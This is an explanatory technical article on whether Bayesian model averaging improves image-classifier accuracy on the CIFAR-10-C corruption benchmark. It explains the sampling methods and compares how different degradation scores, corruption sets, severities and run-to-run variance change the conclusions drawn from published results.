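# Bayesian model averaging and accuracy on corrupted images: what CIFAR-10-C results show

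## Bayesian model averaging and the CIFAR-10-C benchmark

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) averages the predictions of many settings of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and gives more influence to settings that the training data make more probable. Ordinary training produces a single setting, and the network uses it for every prediction. For years researchers expected BMA to cope better than a single network when test images are noisy, blurred or otherwise worse than the training images. The usual test of this is CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, released it alongside a larger collection built from ImageNet, the standard large dataset for image recognition.

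### From an image to class probabilities

The undamaged dataset, CIFAR-10, holds 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They are colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and each belongs to one of ten classes such as frog, ship or truck. A network receives an image as 3,072 numbers, three colour intensities for each of 1,024 pixels. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces ten scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, one per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

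$$p(y = k \mid x, w) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the label and $w$ the full list of weights. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly. The probabilities depend on $w$, so with different weights the probability that the same photograph shows a frog might drop from 95% to 40%.

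Most experiments on this subject use residual networks (ResNets), image networks with shortcut connections that skip over layers. A ResNet-18, a common mid-sized version, has 11.2 million weights. Fifty thousand labelled photographs are too few to determine that many weights, so ordinary training picks one of many settings that fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions for new images.

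### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The Bayesian approach gives each setting of the weights a probability. It starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, usually an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, a thorough attempt to compute the posterior of a modern image network, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) gave every weight in their CIFAR-10 network a prior variance of 1/5.

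The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ measures how well a setting explains the training data $\mathcal{D}$. It is the product, over all training images, of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so small differences in these probabilities multiply into large differences in likelihood. With only 100 images, a setting that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 has a likelihood about 130,000 times that of one that gives 0.8.

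Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

The integral in the denominator runs over every possible setting of millions of weights, so nobody can compute it. But the numerator is easy to evaluate for any one setting, and sampling methods rely on the denominator cancelling in the ratio of the posterior densities at two settings.

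### The average and its estimate

The BMA prediction for a new image weights each setting's class probabilities by the posterior density of that setting:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

This integral is out of reach too, so in practice researchers draw $M$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior, or from something that stands in for it, and take the plain mean:

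$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

The second formula omits the posterior density because more probable settings already appear more often among the samples. Suppose three samples give a picture of a frog probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for "frog". The average is 0.6, so the prediction is right even though one network was badly wrong. For some CIFAR-10 test images, Izmailov and colleagues saw successive samples swing between probabilities near 1 and near 0 for the true label. They point out that an average of overconfident networks can still be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

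The number of samples varies a good deal between studies. Izmailov and colleagues averaged 720 samples for their main result, while *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, uses 100.

### How the methods obtain their networks

What separates the methods is where the $w_m$ come from. Most of them work with the same quantity, the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior:

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

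Low values of $U$ mean high posterior density.

**MAP training** looks for the single setting of the weights with the lowest $U$, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. It uses only the peak of the posterior, with no averaging. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$, the term $-\log p(w)$ becomes $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\alpha^2$ plus a constant, which penalizes large weights. Weight decay applies the same kind of penalty, so ordinary training with weight decay and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small batches of images, approximates MAP. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses MAP in this sense as its baseline.

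**Deep ensembles** repeat that training several times from different random starting weights and average the class probabilities. The members sit at separate low points of $U$, so they can differ a lot, but nothing ensures that training runs reach each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In *Position*, a paper that argues for sampling methods, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) call deep ensembles a strong baseline but say they are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

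**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** draws samples from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is $U$. The sampler gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for the error of taking finite steps. The accepted positions form the chain of samples.

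The method takes an enormous amount of computation. Izmailov and colleagues took 70,248 steps for each sample, and each step needs the slope of $U$ over the whole training set, which is about as much work as one epoch (one full pass through the data) of normal training. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which comes to more than 60 million epochs in total. They spread the work over 512 specialised processors. They proposed the method as a reference, not for practical use.

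Even that reference is imperfect, since HMC is exact only in the limit of infinitely long chains. The three chains matched well in their predictions. A standard convergence measure, which is 1 when separate chains cannot be told apart, was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. For some individual weights, however, the chains clearly sampled different regions. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that later work has questioned whether these chains fully explore the posterior. In practice, "the true posterior" of a CIFAR-10 network therefore means the best approximation anyone has computed.

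**Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD)** replaces the full-data slope with an estimate $\nabla \widehat{U}$ from a small batch and adds random noise to every update:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \nabla \widehat{U}(w_k) + \sqrt{2\eta}\, \epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. After a warm-up period, the visited weights serve as samples. **SGHMC** adds momentum, so past updates carry over into the next one. Both methods need far less computation than HMC, but both are biased because they skip the accept-or-reject step and because the batches add noise. How much this bias matters is debatable. Sommer and Rügamer argue that, when the steps are small enough, skipping the accept-or-reject step usually causes smaller errors than poor starting points and too few samples.

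**Mean-field variational inference (MFVI)** approximates the posterior by optimisation. It gives each weight an independent Gaussian and adjusts the means and standard deviations until the product of these Gaussians is as close as possible to the posterior. Samples then come from the fitted Gaussians. The method doubles the number of quantities to train and ignores all correlations between weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) rates it as less faithful to the posterior than sampling.

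**Monte Carlo dropout** trains one network while switching off a random fraction of its units at each step, and continues to switch units off at random at test time. Each random pattern gives a slightly different network, and the prediction is the average over many patterns. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) list it among the approximate Bayesian methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and compare it with deep ensembles and variational inference on corrupted images.

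**SWAG** starts from a trained network, keeps running SGD at a constant learning rate and records the weights along the way. It then fits a Gaussian to these weights, centred on their average and with a simplified covariance, and draws samples from it. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, class SWAG among the methods that describe a single "basin", one low region of $U$. MultiSWAG fits one such Gaussian for each of several independent training runs, combining the spread within a basin with the variety of a deep ensemble.

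HMC is thus the only method here that would reach the true posterior with enough computation. Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with several methods that need less computation, using a 20-layer ResNet and the clean CIFAR-10 test images. They measured agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's ten class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images, so a lower value means the method is closer to HMC.

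| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| MFVI | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single SGD network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

Deep ensembles, which many people regard as a non-Bayesian alternative, come about as close to HMC as SGLD does and closer than textbook variational inference. Whether a method is called Bayesian therefore doesn't reliably indicate how closely it matches HMC. The comparison left out dropout and SWAG.

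### Covariate shift

All of these methods learn from clean photographs. Covariate shift is the situation in which the inputs change between training and use while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, write the two distributions as

$$p_{\text{train}}(x, y) = p_{\text{train}}(x)\, p(y \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(x, y) = p_{\text{test}}(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

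Corruption changes the distribution of images but not their correct labels. A blurred photograph of a frog is an unlikely image under $p_{\text{train}}$, but "frog" is still the right answer. But if a CIFAR-10 network receives a picture of a house number, none of its ten labels is right, so accuracy is not meaningful. Ovadia and colleagues tested both cases and scored them separately.

### How CIFAR-10-C is built

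Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a measure of average performance on everyday image damage, as distinct from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change that an attacker could find for a particular network. For a classifier $f$ and a set $C$ of corruption functions they defined corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\, P_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big) \right]$$

CIFAR-10-C measures accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over a fixed list of corruptions. This approximates an ideal average that would reflect how often each corruption occurs in the world.

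CIFAR-10-C has 15 main types of image corruption, grouped into four families. Each family also has one extra type for validation, which means making choices about a model before the final test.

| Family | Main types | Validation type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
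| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

CIFAR-10-C applies each type of corruption to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). Each type has one file, which holds the five corrupted copies of the test set in order of increasing severity. The data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), includes one label file for all the corruption files. The 15 main types make 75 corrupted copies of the test set, or 750,000 images.

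The corruptions are short programs. The software library yamle includes an adaptation of the original code with the settings for 32-pixel images. The Gaussian noise program rescales pixel values to between 0 and 1, adds an independent random number to each, and clips the results to that range. The random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.04 at severity 1 and 0.10 at severity 5. Pixelation shrinks the image to 95% of its width at severity 1 and 65% (20 pixels) at severity 5, then enlarges it back to 32 pixels. The contrast program moves every pixel towards the image's average colour, keeping 75% of the original difference at severity 1 and 15% at severity 5.

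Severity levels only rank the strength of a corruption. The Gaussian noise settings are 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, so the step from level 1 to 2 is twice the step from level 4 to 5. The levels are also not comparable across datasets. For full-sized ImageNet images, the same code sets severity-5 Gaussian noise at 0.38, almost four times the CIFAR value.

### The protocol

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore ask researchers to train on the ordinary training set, plus any other data they like. They discourage training on the test corruptions and want anyone who does so to state it clearly. Part of their reason is that earlier researchers had found that networks fine-tuned on one kind of blur did not generalise to other kinds, so a good score on a corruption used in training would overstate robustness.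 They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard augmentation, which means randomly cropping and mirroring the training images.

Bayesian experiments often omit even the permitted augmentation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues omitted it because random changes to the images make the likelihood hard to define. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* omits it on CIFAR-10 because it interacts with Bayesian inference in ways that are hard to separate out. Augmentation helps ordinary networks considerably, so the baselines in these experiments are weaker than the best ordinary networks.

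Researchers have followed the rule against training on the test corruptions more consistently than they have followed the standard list of corruption types. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025), which proposes a new posterior approximation, trains only on clean data and tests on the 15 main types. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, and Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues adopted the same set. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues describe 18 transformations, include speckle noise from the validation group, and report their main results only at severity 4. Testing on a validation type is fine if nobody tuned a model on it. But CIFAR-10-C accuracies from different papers are directly comparable only if the types and severities match.

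### The question

Researchers disagree about whether averaging over the posterior gives higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C than a single trained network, and whether any gain is larger than the gain on clean images. Answering the second question requires a score that compares corrupted accuracy with clean accuracy, and researchers use several that can rank the same two models differently. Some researchers expect a benefit because networks that agree on clean images may fail in different ways on corrupted ones. Others hold that averaging lowers corrupted accuracy when the samples come close to the true posterior, or that it raises accuracy everywhere and adds nothing specific to corruption. In October 2026, Sørensen and colleagues still described the benefit of approximate averaging under distribution shift as unsettled.

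## How accuracy degradation scores are defined and computed

Every degradation score starts from the same two measurements, a model's accuracy on the clean test images and its accuracy on the corrupted copies. Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be the clean accuracy in percent, and let $A_{s,c}$ be the accuracy on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. Corrupted accuracy is the mean of these values over a set $C$ of corruption types and a set $S$ of severities:

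$$A_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|S|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{s \in S} A_{s,c}$$

When computed over the 15 main corruption types and all five severities, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is the mean of 75 accuracies. For a Bayesian model average, researchers average the class probabilities across models before counting correct answers.

Papers define accuracy degradation in different ways. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses "clean-to-shifted degradation" for the drop from clean CIFAR-10 test accuracy to CIFAR-10-C accuracy, and treats it as a check on a different quantity, the gap between training accuracy and shifted accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich use "performance degradation" for a ratio that also involves an older network's errors. Papers on Bayesian averaging often report only the accuracies. For example, the main comparison in Izmailov and colleagues lists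 clean and corrupted accuracy separately, with no score that combines them.

### Drops in points and in percent

The absolute drop is the number of percentage points that a model loses:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corr}}$$

The relative drop divides this loss by clean accuracy, which gives the share of its clean accuracy that the model loses:

$$\Delta_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corr}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

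A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% has an absolute drop of 18 points and a relative drop of 20%. A model that falls from 60% to 45% has an absolute drop of 15 points and a relative drop of 25%. Absolute and relative drop can therefore rank the same two models differently.

A model can have a small drop under either formula and still be inaccurate. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its 10 classes, so a program that answers "frog" for every picture is right 10% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, and both of its drops are zero. Milder versions of this problem are common. Any change that lowers clean accuracy and leaves corrupted accuracy unchanged makes both drops smaller.

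The accuracies Izmailov and colleagues published for their 20-layer ResNet make a good worked example. They used 16 corruption types at all five severities, trained every method on the same images, and averaged three independent runs. The first two columns of numbers are theirs, and the other two are calculated from them. The last two rows are versions of SGHMC, a stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum. One varies its step size in cycles, and the other also rescales the steps for each weight.

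| Method | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 70.91 | 18.73 | 20.9% |
| Single SGD network | 83.44 | 71.04 | 12.40 | 14.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 76.99 | 11.50 | 13.0% |
| Variational inference (MFVI) | 86.45 | 75.40 | 11.05 | 12.8% |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 78.80 | 10.52 | 11.8% |
| SGHMC | 89.38 | 78.20 | 11.18 | 12.5% |
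| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.63 | 76.43 | 13.20 | 14.7% |
| SGHMC, cyclical and rescaled | 87.46 | 73.42 | 14.04 | 16.1% |

HMC, the closest approximation to the true posterior, has the highest clean accuracy. On corrupted images it ties with a single ordinary network, since only 0.13 points separate them. But HMC drops 18.7 points and the single network drops 12.4. The difference between two drops always splits into two parts:

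$$\Delta_a - \Delta_b = (A_{\text{clean},a} - A_{\text{clean},b}) - (A_{\text{corr},a} - A_{\text{corr},b})$$

For HMC and SGD, this gives $6.33 = 6.20 - (-0.13)$. Almost all of HMC's extra drop comes from its higher accuracy on clean images.

Whether HMC is less robust than SGD depends on the measure. The two are about equally accurate on corrupted images, so someone who only needs to classify corrupted images could use either. But HMC's accuracy falls much more from clean to corrupted images, which matters to someone who has tested a model only on clean images and wants to estimate its accuracy on corrupted ones.

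Variational inference and the deep ensemble show the opposite problem, in which the less accurate method has the better degradation score under both formulas. Variational inference drops 11.05 points, against 11.50 for the deep ensemble, but it is 2.0 points less accurate on clean images and 1.6 points less accurate on corrupted ones.

Methods are easiest to compare when they have the same clean accuracy. HMC and cyclical SGHMC reach 89.64% and 89.63% on clean images, but 70.91% and 76.43% on corrupted ones, so any sensible score must put cyclical SGHMC ahead on corruption. This is stronger evidence that HMC handles corruption poorly than the comparison with SGD, where the result depends on the choice of score.

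Some researchers compare corrupted error with clean error, and dividing the first by the second changes the order of the methods again. HMC's error rises from 10.36% to 29.09%, a factor of 2.8. The deep ensemble's error doubles, from 11.51% to 23.01%. The single SGD network's error rises from 16.56% to 28.96%, a factor of 1.7, which is the smallest increase of any method in the table. By this ratio, the least accurate method on clean images looks like the most robust, because its clean error was already large.

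### Mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed two scores together with the ImageNet version of the benchmark, ImageNet-C. Both use top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice is wrong. Write $E^f_{\text{clean}}$ for the clean error of a classifier $f$ and $E^f_{s,c}$ for its error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides the object more than a change in brightness does. To put the types on a similar scale, they divided each classifier's error by that of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

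$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean of the 15 values of $\text{CE}^f_c$, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. The formula doesn't include clean accuracy, so mCE is a rescaled error on corrupted images and doesn't by itself measure degradation.

Their second score, relative mCE, brings clean error in. It subtracts each network's clean error before taking the ratio:

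$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

For each corruption type, relative mCE divides the model's absolute accuracy drop, summed over severities, by AlexNet's drop on the same type. It then averages these ratios over the 15 types.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Results on Gaussian noise illustrate how a model can score below 100 on the first measure and above 100 on the second. AlexNet's error on noisy images, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6%. ResNet-50's error is 80% of that, or about 70.9%. AlexNet's error on clean images is 43.5%, so noise adds 45.1 points. ResNet-50's clean error is only 23.9%, so noise adds 47.0 points. The ratio 47.0/45.1 is 1.04, and the published relative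 score for this corruption is 104.

The same calculation for all 15 types, using the paper's rounded scores, gives AlexNet an accuracy of 56.5% on clean images and about 21% on corrupted ones. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% to about 39%. ResNet-50 is far more accurate on corrupted images, but it loses about 37 points, while AlexNet loses about 35. The relative drop, which is the loss as a share of clean accuracy, is smaller for ResNet-50, at about 49% against 63%. Two scores with "relative" in their names therefore rank the two networks in opposite orders.

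| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images. Other networks in their comparison did improve on both mCE and relative mCE. For example, DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE and a much lower relative mCE.

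Relative mCE gives more weight to corruptions that add less to AlexNet's error, because it divides by that added error. JPEG compression adds 17.2 points to AlexNet's error and Gaussian noise adds 45.1, so a point of accuracy lost to JPEG compression raises a new network's relative mCE about 2.6 times as much as a point lost to Gaussian noise. SqueezeNet, a small network, scores 229 on JPEG compression, which raises its relative mCE from about 110 to 117.9.

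### Different scores under the name mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even an imaginary one that is always wrong. Later papers have used other baselines, so numbers reported as mCE are now on quite different scales.

The published AlexNet errors are for ImageNet images, so the simplest option for CIFAR-10-C is to divide by a baseline error of 100%. In *ODF-Net*, Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026) define mCE as 100 minus corrupted accuracy. They report 29.84 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C and 24.03 for their own network, and warn that these values are not comparable with AlexNet-normalised ones. The gap between 29.84 and ResNet-18's 84.7 on ImageNet-C therefore does not mean that the network is nearly three times better on CIFAR-10-C.

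*Ensemble Model Patching* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests a variational method that keeps several alternatives for a small part of the weights. It reports ImageNet-C scores for ResNet-18 on a scale where its own ordinary ResNet-18, rather than AlexNet, is set to 100. The method's two variants scored 97.8 and 99.5, and Monte Carlo dropout scored 100. A score of 97.8 means 2.2% fewer errors than the ordinary network, averaged over corruption types, whereas on the AlexNet scale it would be a very poor result for a ResNet. Readers can't convert these scores to the AlexNet scale by multiplying by 84.7, the ResNet-18 score in the original benchmark, because the paper's ordinary ResNet-18 had a clean error of 33.9% and the benchmark's had 30.2%.

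*Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks with Stochastic Differential Equations* (2021) uses mCE to mean the average error over 19 corruption types at one severity level, so each model has five mCE values instead of one. It plots these values against severity, alongside the clean error.

The choice of baseline can also change the interpretation of the same data. If the single SGD network in the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues were the baseline, with a score of 100, HMC would have a corrupted-error score of 100.4 and a relative score of 151.0. HMC would therefore be about as good as SGD on the first score and about 50% worse on the second. The deep ensemble would score 79.5 and 92.7, and SGLD 73.2 and 84.8. These scores are ratios of overall averages. A true mCE takes the ratio for each corruption type before averaging, which can change the result.

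### Effective robustness

All of these scores leave open how much a network with a given clean accuracy ought to lose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, answered this by looking at what ordinary networks do. They collected 204 ImageNet models and tested them under 213 conditions. For a given shift, they plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy for the 78 models with ordinary training and fitted a curve $\beta$ through the points. Effective robustness is the distance of a model above or below that curve:

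$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test set. A model with $\rho = 0$ has exactly the $\text{acc}_2$ predicted from its $\text{acc}_1$.

The curve is a straight line on a stretched scale. They converted each accuracy $a$, written as a fraction, to its logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and fitted the line to the converted values:

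$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = m \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b$$

On the logit scale, the step from 90% to 95% accuracy is nearly four times as large as the step from 50% to 55%. This matches the intuition that the last few errors are harder to remove, and the logit scale also gave the best linear fits in their experiments.

In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on shifted images, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. To compute effective robustness, suppose ordinary models follow a line with slope $m = 1$ and intercept $b = -0.5$ (numbers invented for illustration). The line predicts 70.8% shifted accuracy at 80% clean accuracy and 84.5% at 90%. The first model then has an effective robustness of $75 - 70.8 = +4.2$ points, and the second has $76 - 84.5 = -8.5$ points. The predicted drop is 9.2 points at 80% clean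 accuracy and 5.5 points at 90%, so the same drop can be good for one model and bad for another.

This score bears most directly on the claim that averaging only raises ordinary accuracy, because it subtracts the accuracy predicted from clean accuracy. It is also harder to compute than the others, because it needs many comparison models and a curve that fits them. On ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in the same way as the first, the fit was almost perfect, with an $r^2$ of 1.00. On one of the video-frame datasets it was 0.83. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, a single line did not fit. Models weaker than ResNet-50 were near chance and stronger ones improved steeply, so Taori and colleagues fitted the curve in two pieces. They cautioned that the baseline for other shifts may follow a different trend and may depend on things besides clean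 accuracy, such as the type of network. CIFAR-10-C therefore needs a curve fitted to CIFAR-10 models, not one fitted to ImageNet models.

The highest effective robustness they found on ImageNet-C, excluding adversarially trained models with low accuracy, was 14.2 points, for a ResNet-50 trained with two heavy forms of image augmentation. A ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the test corruptions, which the benchmark's protocol discourages, reached 13.3 points.

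A high $\rho$ is not enough to make a method worth using. A method could lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line. So Taori and colleagues added a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ that has the method with the model $f$ it came from:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

Relative robustness ($\tau$) is the gain in shifted accuracy and is unrelated to relative mCE, despite the similar name. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks show why both $\tau$ and effective robustness ($\rho$) are necessary. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, these models had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points, meaning they were more accurate than their clean accuracy predicted. But the ResNet-50 versions had an average $\tau$ of −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate than the networks they replaced. The program that always answers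 "frog" has a $\tau$ of −61 points against the SGD network of Izmailov and colleagues, which rules it out as a robust model.

Effective robustness scores in that experiment also depend heavily on the fitted curve. The experiment has only one ordinary network, the SGD baseline, which is not enough to determine the slope. With a slope of 1 on the logit scale, the line through the SGD result predicts 80.8% corrupted accuracy for a model as accurate as HMC and 80.3% for one as accurate as SGLD, so effective robustness is −9.9 points for HMC and −1.5 for SGLD. With a slope of 0.5, the predictions fall to 76.3% and 76.0%, and the scores become −5.4 and +2.8. HMC is below the line in both cases, but the score for SGLD, which has the highest corrupted accuracy in the table, changes sign. Showing that SGLD adds robustness beyond its clean accuracy would require a set of ordinary networks with clean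 accuracies from about 83% to 90%, which that experiment did not include.

### Which corruptions go into the average

Papers also differ in what they average. Other studies use 15, 16 or 18 corruption types, while *Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks with Stochastic Differential Equations* uses all 19, adding the four validation types to the 15 main ones. *Walking on the Fiber* reports log-likelihood for each corruption. Log-likelihood reflects both accuracy and confidence, so readers cannot calculate an accuracy drop from those results.

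The choice of corruption types affects the average score. For AlexNet on ImageNet-C, adding the four validation types lowers the average error slightly, from 78.9% to 78.1%. The effect can be larger on CIFAR-10-C, where one network's accuracy varies a great deal between types. The ordinary ResNet-18 in Patel and colleagues scored 84.2% on brightness changes and 52.3% on frosted-glass blur. Its average over the 15 types is 70.2%, and leaving out the glass blur would raise it to 71.4%. That 1.2-point change is nearly as large as the 1.6-point gap between variational inference and the deep ensemble in the experiment by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues.

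The mix of corruption types affects the overall score most when a method is weak against one family of corruptions. Noise makes up 3 of the 15 main types and 4 of the 19 in the extended set, which adds speckle noise. If a Bayesian average does especially badly on noise, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found, its overall score depends partly on how many noise types are included.

### One severity or five

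Severity has a larger effect than the list of corruption types, as results from Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) show. In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, they tested transformers, which are networks whose attention layers combine information from different parts of an image. In their two versions, RFF-GPA and RFF-CGP, each attention layer produces a mean and a variance instead of a single output, and the model samples from these. They trained the models on clean CIFAR-10 and reported accuracy at every severity, averaged over 19 corruption types and five runs. The drop at each severity is the clean accuracy minus the accuracy at that severity.

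| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy, all severities | Drop, severity 1 | Drop, all severities | Drop, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 71.5 | 59.8 | 3.4 | 11.7 | 21.2 |
| RFF-GPA | 75.9 | 61.3 | 5.7 | 14.6 | 24.5 |
| RFF-CGP | 73.7 | 58.1 | 7.3 | 15.6 | 24.7 |

The ordinary transformer's drop is 3.4, 11.7 or 21.2 points, depending on which severities are included. At severity 4 alone, which Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues use for their main results, the drop is 15.1 points. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a large comparison of Bayesian methods, reports severities 1, 3 and 5 separately. Each choice is valid, but drops from different papers are comparable only if the severities match.

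The table also shows the problem that HMC posed, this time with a recent method. RFF-GPA is the most accurate model at every severity, but its drop is also larger than the ordinary transformer's at every severity. RFF-CGP is more accurate than the ordinary transformer on clean images but less accurate at every severity. At severity 5 the two new models have nearly the same drop, 24.5 and 24.7 points, so readers need corrupted accuracy to see that RFF-GPA improves on the ordinary transformer there and RFF-CGP does worse.

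Scores at a single severity can also hide differences between methods. On CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that the gap between deep ensembles and methods that sample around one trained network widened at severity 5. A comparison using only mild corruptions would understate that gap.

### The spread between training runs

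Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can have nearly the same accuracy on clean images but quite different accuracy on corrupted ones. Over three runs of the ordinary ResNet-18, Patel and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.32 points on clean CIFAR-10 and 1.20 points on CIFAR-10-C. It was 3.75 points on Gaussian noise and only 0.19 on brightness. The large spread on noise makes sense, since training on clean images does little to determine how a network treats noisy ones. Their redesigned network had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points on CIFAR-10-C, so the spread also depends on the network.

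Averaging many networks also reduces the spread in accuracy. In the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, corrupted accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.80 points for a single SGD network and 0.39 points for the 50-member ensemble. When an average is compared with a single network, the average's accuracy is therefore more stable, while the single network's may be unusually high or low by chance.

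If runs vary in a roughly Gaussian way, a 95% confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side. On corrupted images, that gives ±4.5 points for SGD and ±2.3 for HMC, so the 0.13 points between them don't show which is more accurate. HMC trails the deep ensemble by 6.1 points, which is a reliable difference because the ensemble's interval is only about ±1.0 and HMC's is ±2.3. The accuracy drops of variational inference and the ensemble differ by 0.45 points, which is too little to rank them.

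The plus-or-minus signs in published tables have different meanings. Izmailov and colleagues and Patel and colleagues give standard deviations over three runs, while Mahfoozi and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals over five runs for their corruption results. The uncertainty of an accuracy drop has to be computed from the drop in each run, not from the separate uncertainties of clean and corrupted accuracy, because the two may rise and fall together from run to run. The cleanest design pairs the runs. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* does this by building each approximate posterior from its own trained network and matching the random seeds across methods. Differences in starting weights then largely cancel when the Bayesian method is compared with the network it started from.

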